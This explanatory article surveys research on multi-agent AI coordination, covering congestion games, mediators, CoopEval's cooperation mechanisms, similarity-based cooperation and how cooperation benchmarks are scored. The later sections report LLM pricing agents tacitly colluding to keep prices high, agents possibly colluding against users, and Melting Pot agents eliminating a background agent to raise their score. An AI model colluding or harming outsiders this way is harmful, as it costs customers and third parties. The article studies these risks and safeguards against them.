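Random choice averages fewer than eight completions because the number of agents at A varies. Eight completions require six or seven agents at A, which happens only about half the time when each agent chooses A with probability 7/9. No other probability does noticeably better. Identical agents with identical information can't improve on this average in a single round, because they all choose with the same probabilities.

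None of the five models tested did that well. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to A and completed about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9. With the eight others at A, an agent had a 67 per cent chance of success there but would have been certain to succeed at B, so rushing to A was not in its own interest either. Luna and Haiku still rushed to A when told that nine agents were competing.

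Sharing the record could still help. It raised Sol's completions from 2.1 to 6.0, because few of Sol's agents had tried A without it. But when the researchers cut A's capacity to three, the same accurate record lowered Luna's completions from 4.7 to 3.8. Crowding did not reduce completions when only six jobs remained or when the agents had another round.

### A number with no instructions

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The researchers used the same 24 numbers equally often in both arrangements, so only the grouping changed.

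| Average jobs completed | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Giving agents different numbers helped Sol and Gemini groups because the agents used their numbers to choose. In an earlier test, Sol agents with numbers below 0.7 never chose B, while most of those with higher numbers did. When every agent in a Sol group got the same high number, most of them chose B and the group completed only two to four jobs. Across all the groups, Sol agents chose A almost equally often whether group members had the same number or different ones, so the gain came entirely from the mix of choices within each group.

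Haiku agents always chose A, whatever number they received. They did split between A and B when the researchers told them to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Haiku and Sol agents both followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A designer therefore can't assume that varied information will produce varied choices, and has to test each model.

### The warning that kept everyone in the jam

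Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari found in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) that telling agents to expect a crowd can make crowding worse. They had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. The trip on either road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so an even split gave everyone a one-hour trip.

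| Daily message to every agent | Typical travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes |

With the warning, about 96 per cent of agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, any one of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching. The jam lasted even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

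People handled the same warning much better. Twelve groups of 20 people had an average travel time of about 62 minutes, whether they saw the warning or yesterday's travel times. Some people regularly followed the warning while others avoided doing so, which may have kept the roads balanced. The researchers then mixed people and agents in groups of 20 and gave everyone the warning.

| Group | People's average | Agents' average | Group average |
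|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. This brought the group's average travel time well below the 96 minutes of groups with only agents, but where agents were the majority, the agents had the longer trips. If they had been travelling for users, those users would have been stuck in traffic. The experiment assigned travel times only to players in a game, so it did not test what would happen to real customers.

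The size of the effect varied by model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before answering, its time with the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes. Every prompt told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other.

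Warning only some agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 agents, travel time was 65 minutes when five received the warning and the other 15 saw the previous day's times, compared with 71 minutes when nobody received the warning and 95 when everybody did.

### Different advice that each party wants to follow

Game theory has a more deliberate way to get parties to choose different actions from one another. In 1974, Robert Aumann described a mediator who picks a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each party only its own action. This is a correlated equilibrium if no party can gain by ignoring its recommendation while the others follow theirs. The mediator doesn't need to enforce the recommendations, but the parties must trust it to draw them with the stated probabilities.

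Suppose the nine agents know the capacities, and a mediator sends two of them, chosen at random, to B and the other seven to A.

| Recommendation | Chance of success if the agent follows it | Chance if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 6/7 (86%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| Go to B | 100% | 3/4 (75%) |

Every agent does best by following its recommendation. Before the draw, each has an 8 in 9 chance of finishing its job, compared with 6 in 9 when they all go to A, so the plan is a positive-sum outcome. Sending six agents to A and three to B would also complete eight jobs, but that plan would be unstable, because an agent sent to B could raise its chance of success from 67 to 86 per cent by switching to A.

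*Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proposes this kind of voluntary, private recommendation for airlines that share a virtual queue. There is some evidence that people follow such advice. In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022), 33 people each chose routes for 100 rounds, and in the long run their choices closely matched the private recommendations.

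### When the advice has to stay secret

The mediator could publish the full list of server assignments and the agents would still follow it. Other plans work only if the parties can't see each other's recommendations. Consider a game of Chicken with these payoffs:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

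Half the time, the mediator tells both drivers to swerve. The other half, it picks one at random to go straight and tells the other to swerve. A driver told to swerve knows there is a two in three chance that the other driver was told the same. Swerving and going straight then both yield 4.67 on average, so the driver gains nothing by disobeying. A driver told to go straight gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving.

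Under the mediator's plan, the two drivers' payoffs total 10.5 on average, compared with 9.33 if each randomises alone in equilibrium. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), 10.5 is the highest total of any correlated equilibrium. But if the drivers could read each other's messages, each would want to go straight whenever both had been told to swerve, and the plan would fail. The mediator can publish its odds in advance but must keep each driver's message private until both have acted.

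A similar conflict with openness arises on real roads, where conditions change and a planner may know more than the drivers. In *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como (2023) note that public signals, including full disclosure, are known to be inefficient at minimising travel time. They study private route recommendations instead, and find that the planner can reach the best result more easily when conditions are more uncertain. The planner's advantage therefore depends partly on knowing things the drivers don't. Withholding information may be acceptable for minor delays, but every driver needs to know about a collapsed bridge.

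An operator can give agents different advice and still treat them equally if a fair draw decides who gets which advice. In the server plan, agents sent to B do better than those sent to A, but every agent has the same chance of being sent to B. An operator could instead always send its best customers to B, and users who saw only their own recommendations would have trouble noticing. If the operator published all the recommendations after each round, users could check for this, and no one could exploit the list beforehand.

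## What makes self-interested parties keep to a cooperative outcome?

Agents choosing between two servers can follow a mediator's private recommendations because each does best by complying. In a social dilemma, advice alone fails because a party told to cooperate does better by ignoring the advice. A buyer and seller who agree to trade a refund for removing a review face this problem.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest case. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice.

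| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore dominant, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. Both players can see that they would get 2 each if both cooperated, but they still end up with 1 each.

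The same thing can happen when the parties' goals are almost identical. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) imagine two AI agents that each provide half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker half, so the public wants both agents to choose 7. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 points if it chose the lower quality, or 2 points if they tie.

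If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, but then the other does better by dropping to 5, and so on until both are at zero and get 2 each. Both choosing zero is the only equilibrium, and it is terrible for the public and bad for both agents. A longer scale doesn't help. If quality ran from 0 to 1,000, a bonus of 4 would hardly matter to either agent, but each would still gain by going one step lower than the other. In a talk with the same title, Conitzer (2023) concluded that "aligning individual AI systems is not enough".

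### Four ways to change the game

The players in these games already know which outcome is better, so a remedy has to change the consequences of defecting. *CoopEval* compares four ways to do this: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts.

With repetition, the same players may meet again. Suppose that after each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma there is a probability δ of another, and that both players use permanent punishment: they cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. A player who always cooperates expects to earn

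2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when δ is 1/2 or more. When δ is 0.8, cooperating earns 10 and defecting earns 7. When δ is 0.4, cooperating earns 3.33 and defecting earns 3.67, so the threat is too weak to deter defection.

Repeated play sustains cooperation only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round, so they would have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. They describe simulations of players on a social network in which everyone could sustain cooperation until a gradual change in conditions suddenly left nobody able to.

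Reputation extends the threat of punishment to people who may never meet again. If Ana cheats one partner and all her later partners see this and defect against her, she loses as much as she would if she kept meeting the same partner. But her partners need to know a lot about each other. Suppose Ben punishes Ana by defecting, and Cara meets Ben next. If Cara sees only that Ben defected, she may take him for a cheat and punish him too, which would discourage people from punishing anyone. To judge Ben fairly, Cara has to know what Ana did before meeting him.

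A mediator can sustain cooperation even in a single encounter if the players can let it act for them. Advice alone isn't enough, because defecting remains the dominant strategy. Suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of anyone who delegates alone. A player's own payoffs are then as follows:

| Player's choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
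|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant. The players must be able to trust the mediator to do what it announced.

Contracts attach a price to defecting. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator will pay the cooperator 1.5 points.

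| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now dominant, so both players cooperate and nobody has to pay. Any payment *t* above 1 has this effect, because defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − *t*, which is less than 2, and cooperating with a defector earns *t*, which is more than 1. In the dispute over the refund and the review, the payment would have to be more than 30 points.

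A contract that makes defectors pay needs someone to detect defection and collect the payment, and both players must accept its terms. *CoopEval* cites earlier work showing that promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player makes them alone. Contracts also require something the players can transfer, which they may not have if the thing at stake has sentimental value.

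*CoopEval* proves that all four mechanisms can work in many games besides this one. If every player strictly prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the players the better payoffs. No player would gain by departing from this new equilibrium at any stage, even after someone had cheated. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation also needs full records, including those of partners' partners.

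But the theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. Two players who expect each other to defect can still reject every contract, ignore the mediator and defect. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents will reach the better equilibrium.

### How well language models use the mechanisms

*CoopEval* tested six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each played against every combination of the others, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions in four social dilemmas:

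- The Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs above.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the game about the quality of a service. Two sellers choose a price from $2 to $5, and the cheaper one earns a bonus at the other's expense.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest another $4 in a business that quadruples the money, and the owner decides whether to share the returns.
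- A public goods game, in which three players can each contribute to a pool that grows by half and is then split equally.

The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. In the repetition and reputation setups, there was an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, and models saw records of the last three rounds. In the mediator and contract setups, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the players voted, and they then played under the winning proposal.

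The scores below are averages over the four games. A score of 0 is what players get when everyone defects, and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation: partner's own record | 0.321 | Not tested |
| Reputation: also partners' partners | 0.227 | Not tested |
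| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts and mediators worked best, partly because a group needed only one good proposal. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval in 70 to 90 per cent of cases.

Some players can lose out even when the average payoff is high. In the public goods game, everyone gets 1 point if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does. Under contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 and Qwen averaged 1.78. The margins of error are wide because each combination had only three runs, but the results suggest that an agent can sign a contract that leaves its user worse off than no contract would.

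The last column of the table shows what happens if people switch to the models that earn the most, based on a simulation that made successful models more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the other models exploited GPT-4o's occasional cooperation, so it died out and the average score fell. With a mechanism, the models that cooperated well earned more and took over. The models did not learn, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen if developers trained agents to exploit a particular mechanism.

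In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can understand what has changed and act on it. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator, the agent's final decision is only whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret past behavior and guess what it implies about future behavior.

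Some of the results fit this explanation. Reputation worked less well when histories were longer, and models mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 per cent of their decisions under the reputation mechanism, far more than under any other. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. But nobody has tested the explanation by varying legibility alone.

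Tewolde also cautions that the ranking applies only to these versions of the mechanisms. The vote may explain some of the success of mediators and contracts, and reputation might do better if agents could first agree on what counts as bad behaviour. The games are simple, and the software carried out every contract perfectly. A real contract between two users' agents would need someone to decide, for example, whether a late delivery counted as a breach.

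### Cooperation between similar agents

An agent might also cooperate because it expects the other to think as it does. If it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, both will make the same choice. They will get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, which seems to favour cooperating.

Philosophers disagree about whether a player should cooperate with a copy of itself. Under evidential decision theory it should, because choosing to cooperate is good evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Under causal decision theory it should defect, because its choice does not cause the copy's, and defecting earns more whatever the copy does. The question seldom matters for people, but it may matter for AI agents, since many users' agents may run on the same model.

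*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to agents that are only partly alike. Suppose both players plan to cooperate and one considers defecting. If the other would make the same switch with probability *b*, defecting earns 1 with probability *b* and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3 − 2*b*. That is less than the 2 each player earns from mutual cooperation if *b* is above 1/2, so players who reason this way will cooperate if they are more than 50 per cent similar.

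The researchers gave nine models a similarity score and had them play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at a score of 0, cooperated more as it rose, and always cooperated once it reached somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity, in 70 per cent of its decisions, and not at all at 100. Each model made only ten decisions at each score, so the exact rates are rough.

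A score is useful only if it predicts how the other agent will behave, but most models did not check this. Telling five of them that the score came from a particular test, such as questions about moral dilemmas or expert knowledge, made little difference to how much they cooperated. Only DeepSeek and Gemma were more cautious when the score came from random coin tosses or dice rolls, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 per cent. A dishonest agent could exploit this by presenting a high but meaningless score.

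With real similarity scores, how much two models gained from cooperating depended on the test used to measure similarity. The models often agreed on moral questions and personality tests, and with scores from those they achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain. With scores from a hard exam, on which they gave different answers, they achieved about 2 per cent. Models often overestimated their similarity to others when they judged it themselves.

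Reading the other agent's code gives stronger evidence than a score does. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates at random 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates the other player's program and copies its choice. Two such programs always cooperate, and the random choices ensure that the chain of simulations eventually stops. A program that always defects would average only 1.02 points against this one in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, compared with 2 for cooperating. For this to work, each player has to be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run.

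### Why not build agents that cooperate anyway?

Instead of relying on these mechanisms, a developer could train agents to act morally, and a user could instruct an agent to consider others. Such an agent could cooperate even in a single anonymous encounter, where no one can punish cheating or enforce a contract.

But an open market includes agents from many developers, and users would abandon agents that others could easily exploit, much as simulated selection eliminated GPT-4o. Instructions to be kind are therefore most useful where one organisation, such as a clinic or a laboratory, controls all the agents.

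More capable models will not necessarily be more cooperative either. *CoopEval* cites two studies from 2025, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less and more often left others to contribute to a common good. In *CoopEval*'s own tests, the recent models without built-in reasoning also defected, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. These agents were also following instructions to maximise their own points.

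More capable models can be better at cooperating once cooperation is in their interest. When a mediator was available, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.87 and GPT-4o 0.24, partly because GPT-4o often failed to delegate to the mediator even after recognising that delegating was its best choice.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

The main objection to all these mechanisms is that they can sustain any kind of cooperation, including collusion between sellers at their customers' expense. Two competing shops, for example, cooperate by keeping prices high, and either one defects by cutting its prices.

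Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs them $10 per unit, and set prices in whole dollars. Customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. At $11, 100 people buy a lamp, and ten fewer buy for each extra dollar. Competition pushes the price down to $11, but the shops would earn more if both charged $15.

| | Both charge $11 | Both charge $15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
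| Lamps sold | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Shops' total profit | $100 | $300 | +$200 |
| Extra paid by the 60 who still buy | | | −$240 |
| Loss to the 40 who no longer buy | | | −$80 |
| Total for shops and customers | | | −$120 |

*The 40 people who stop buying would each have gained $2 on average from a lamp at $11.*

Moving from $11 to $15 is a Pareto improvement for the shops, which together gain $200 a day, but their customers lose $320. A shop that cut its price to $14 would win all 70 customers and earn $280 that day, instead of its usual $150. If the other shop then returned to $11 for good, the first would earn only $50 a day from then on. The threat of permanent punishment therefore sustains the high price as long as the chance of another day's trading is at least about 57 per cent, and for most shops it is close to 100 per cent.

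The shops could also keep prices high by signing a contract that fines whoever cuts them, or by letting one pricing service act for both. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against their users or other people. Contracts and shared services at least leave evidence of an agreement, which competition law generally requires to establish a violation, while repeated interaction leaves only a record of prices.

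### AI sellers that keep prices high

Collusion can arise without anyone asking for it. In Calvano and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), simple learning programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts for a while, then gradually returned to high prices.

Language models do this without the long training those programs needed. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The instructions came in two versions, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. One version warned against undermining profitability, and total profits came close to what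 a monopolist would earn. Prices were lower under the other, which mentioned that lower prices sell more goods.

The agents kept prices high partly to avoid retaliation. When researchers rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent charged substantially more. A later version of the study, from August 2026, found similar results with GPT-5.2.

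The risk of collusion depends on who is competing. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the patience of DeepSeek-R1 agents acting as sellers in a simulated market. Patient agents tried to maximise long-term profit, while short-sighted ones considered only profit in the current period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
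| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that a market with several different sellers is fairly safe, but other models behave differently. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in each market and measured how much of the extra profit available to a monopolist they captured. Markets of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents captured 79 per cent, Gemini markets 72 per cent, and DeepSeek markets 24 per cent.

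High prices can harm buyers without benefiting sellers. Markets of GPT-5 nano agents produced no extra profit for the sellers, but this didn't help customers, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Conitzer describes a similar case involving two booksellers on Amazon. One seller's program priced a biology book slightly below the other's copy, while the other's program charged about 1.27 times the first one's price. The price reached about $24 million before it came back down.

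Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion in Lee's experiment. Only markets with one seller running each model were significantly less collusive than the average market where all sellers ran the same model. Gemini tended to push the price up, but in mixed markets it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. A regulator that punished whoever raised prices first might therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

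All of these markets were simulations, but there is some evidence from real ones. For example, Lee cites a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did.

### Making collusion harder

Changing what agents earn reduces collusion more than telling them not to collude. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three safeguards on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, using the instructions that had led to higher prices in Fish and colleagues' study. Each unit cost the sellers 1. The collusion index below is 0 at the competitive price (about 1.47) and 1 at the monopoly price (about 1.93).

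| Safeguard | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| An extra seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 |

*The extra seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.38, so the last index uses a different scale.*

The simulation deducted expected damages from a seller's profit, and the deduction grew the longer and further the seller priced above the competitive level. The agents saw their lower earnings but never the formula. Lee describes a similar pattern in another experiment from 2026, where outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban written into the prompt did not.

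Garra ran each condition only seven times, with one model, and regards the results as exploratory. To calculate damages, a real regulator would also have to estimate the competitive price, which the experiment's formulas fixed for the simulated regulator. If the estimate was too low, the regulator would punish honest sellers. Adding a seller avoids this problem, but a regulator can't easily create a new competitor in every market.

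Keppo and colleagues recommend limiting how much data competitors share and encouraging them to use different kinds of algorithm. Their evidence for variety is strongest when the algorithms work in very different ways. A language model paired with one of the older learning programs raised prices by only 2 to 8 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for a large and a small version of the same language model.

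The records that let sellers punish a price cut can also support honest trade, so limiting data involves a trade-off. A marketplace could show buyers whether a seller delivers on time without giving sellers a live feed of each other's sales. Hiding prices from rivals is harder, because buyers need prices to compare offers and a rival's agent can read the same page. Tewolde therefore argues that researchers should ask whom cooperation benefits and whom it harms, instead of assuming that more cooperation is safer.

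## How should a system that claims to benefit everyone be tested?

Two parties who accept a mediator's deal might have reached the same deal without the mediator, missed a better one, or made somebody else worse off. A test therefore has to measure more than whether the parties agreed, and compare the results with what would have happened without the system.

### Scoring one deal

Mia and Tom again have three deals on the Pareto frontier. Deal A is worth 10 points to Mia and 2 to Tom, B is worth 7 and 4, and C is worth 5 to each. Suppose they would settle on their own for a deal worth 5 and 2, but a system helps them reach one worth 6 and 3.

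In the formulas below, *x*ᵢ is what party *i* gets with the system and *b*ᵢ is what that party would have got without it. *T* is the highest possible total, *C* is the cost to outsiders, *n* is the number of parties, and Σ means the sum over all parties.

| Measure | Formula | Mia and Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over having no system | Σ(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Share of the available gain | Σ(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) / (*T* − Σ*b*ᵢ) | 2/5 = 40% |
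| Distance from the frontier | Largest *d* for which some deal gives every party at least *x*ᵢ + *d* | 1 |
| Worst-off party's result | Smallest *x*ᵢ | 3 |
| Evenness (Jain's index) | (Σ*x*ᵢ)² / (*n* Σ*x*ᵢ²) | 81/90 = 0.90 |
| Gain after outside costs | Σ(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) − *C* | 2 − 4 = −2 |

The system's deal gives each party one more point. This raises their total from 7 to 9, closing 2 points of the 5-point gap to the best total of 12. Deal B, though, would have given each of them another point. If a neighbour loses 4 points because of the system's deal, the three people together are worse off than before.

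The measures also disagree about which deal is best:

| Outcome | Mia, Tom | Share of available gain | Distance from frontier | Worst-off party | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system | 5, 2 | 0% | 2 | 2 | 0.84 |
| With the system | 6, 3 | 40% | 1 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Deal A | 10, 2 | 100% | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Deal B | 7, 4 | 80% | 0 | 4 | 0.93 |
| Deal C | 5, 5 | 60% | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |

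Deal A captures all the available gain, but Tom gets no more than he would have without the system. Deal C does best for the worst-off party and is perfectly even, but Mia gains nothing from it. Deal B is the only one that is both on the frontier and better for Tom and Mia than being on their own.

The starting point matters as much as the formula. If the starting point is no deal, which is worth zero to both Mia and Tom, the system's deal gives them 9 of 12 possible points, or 75 per cent. They would have got 7 points, or 58 per cent, without the system, so a developer who advertised the 75 per cent would be taking credit for those 7 points too.

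Distance from the frontier can be misleading if the frontier leaves out someone affected. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) plots language models' payoffs in a bidding game alongside all the payoffs they could have had. The equilibrium is far from the frontier, but agents instructed to save money by keeping bids low moved towards the frontier and settled at the highest total payoff. That total includes only the bidders' payoffs, and whoever receives the bids gets less.

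Jain and Chiu proposed their fairness index for shared computer systems in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*. The index equals 1 when everyone gets the same amount and falls to 1/*n* when one of *n* parties gets everything. It ignores how much there is to share, so a deal worth 1 point to each party scores the same as one worth 5 to each. Applying it to gains instead of results is riskier, because a system that left each party one point worse off would also score 1, since squaring removes the minus signs.

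Testers also have to decide what counts as equal. *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) argues that when the index compares what people receive with what they asked for, it always favours proportional shares, even when these don't suit the problem. If the four researchers who shared a token budget each received 35 per cent of their request, the allocation would score 1, even though Rosa's project could have waited until Friday.

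Satisfaction needs a separate measure, usually a survey. Mia and Tom may be delighted with 6 and 3 because neither knows about deal B. Similarly, people in Anthropic's market rated their deals about equally fair whether they had the stronger or the weaker agent. Dissatisfaction matters too, because a party who gains but feels cheated may break the agreement or stop using the system.

### Designing the test

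Researchers can estimate what would have happened without the system by randomly assigning some parties to manage without it. Comparing people who chose a mediator with people who didn't is less reliable, because those who choose one may be more willing to settle. The groups also have to be large. A study would need about 800 disputes in each group, compared with fewer than 60 in the jersey dispute experiment, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference seen there, a fall in impasses from 54 to 47 per cent.

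A second baseline should be a simple rule. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, a fixed price secures 75 per cent of the maximum gain, so an AI mediator that secured 70 per cent would be better than nothing but worse than the fixed price.

The test also has to include parties who lie. In the refund dispute, a mediator using Nash's rule would get a perfect score if both parties were honest, but it can fail to find any deal when both misstate their priorities. Researchers could use agents from ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* as difficult parties. The league, part of a long-running contest for negotiating programs, rewards agents both for the agreement they reach and for how well they mislead their opponents.

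Some conditions are easy to simulate, but simulation answers only part of the question:

| Condition | What simulation can show | What needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar partners | Whether an agent copes with other models and strategies | Whether it copes with human habits and moods |
| False reports | How much a given lie costs each party | Which lies people tell, and how often |
| Agents of unequal strength | How the gains divide | Whether users notice and object |
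| Larger groups | How results change as agents are added | Whether members accept the outcome |
| Real stakes | Little, since agents only score points | Whether people keep the deal when it costs them something |

Testers should report results for the weaker side separately, because a strong agent's gains can hide a weak agent's losses in an average. They should also vary group size, because some failures increase with it. In the token-budget tests, for example, the share of agents that did anything fell sharply as teams grew.

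A large advantage of simulation is that researchers set the parties' true values and can calculate exactly what each one gained. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) uses this to examine price negotiations, and the simulated environment checks the agents' behaviour, so the test needs no human labelling. It looks beyond the share of negotiations that end in a deal, because an agent could reach 100 per cent by accepting every offer. The paper acknowledges that it still needs studies with people and negotiations over several issues.

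*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) also relies on known payoffs. It places the behaviour of 41 language models in six games between two reference points, the Nash equilibrium (the selfish outcome) and the Pareto optimum.

In tests with people, nobody can observe participants' true values directly, and even the priorities they state honestly shift. Paying people according to priorities they set beforehand, as the jersey experiments did, is a useful compromise, though a bonus of a few dollars matters far less than a home or a job. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI-Facilitated Human Cooperation* reports that participants at a 2025 retreat suggested starting with low-stakes uses and moving to higher stakes as systems are shown to work. They also wanted systems for public deliberation to withstand malicious inputs and Sybil attacks,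 in which one person poses as many.

### Melting Pot and the trouble with one score

The best-known early test of cooperation with strangers is Melting Pot, a collection of simple video games for learning agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) revised and expanded it.

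Each scenario combines a game world with a set of background agents that the organisers trained. Entrants train their own "focal" agents in the same world, but these don't meet the background agents until the test. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority and have to keep cooperating when unfamiliar agents arrive. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to the background agents' conventions. A strategy can succeed in one mode and fail in the other, because one agent overusing a shared resource may do little harm, while a whole population doing so destroys it.

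Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report on a 2023 competition that used four of the games. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, which had 51 scenarios they had not been able to inspect. Eight teams beat the best existing method. The score was the average return of an entry's *m* focal agents:

score = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₘ) / *m*

This leaves out the background agents. Suppose two focal agents and one background agent share a territory and earn 3 points each. If the focal agents eliminate the background agent and then earn 4 each, their score rises but the group's total falls from 9 to 8. Something similar happened in one video from the contest, where two focal agents worked together to kill the only background agent and then shared its territory.

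The winning team wrote its agents' behaviour by hand for each game, including a way to tell focal agents from background ones, then adjusted the rules after watching the agents play. Teams with high scores often left the background agents badly off, especially when they used hand-written rules. The top two teams ranked highest because of a few games and did very poorly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked entries on each game separately and used several measures of welfare. They recommend tracking what happens to the background agents in future.

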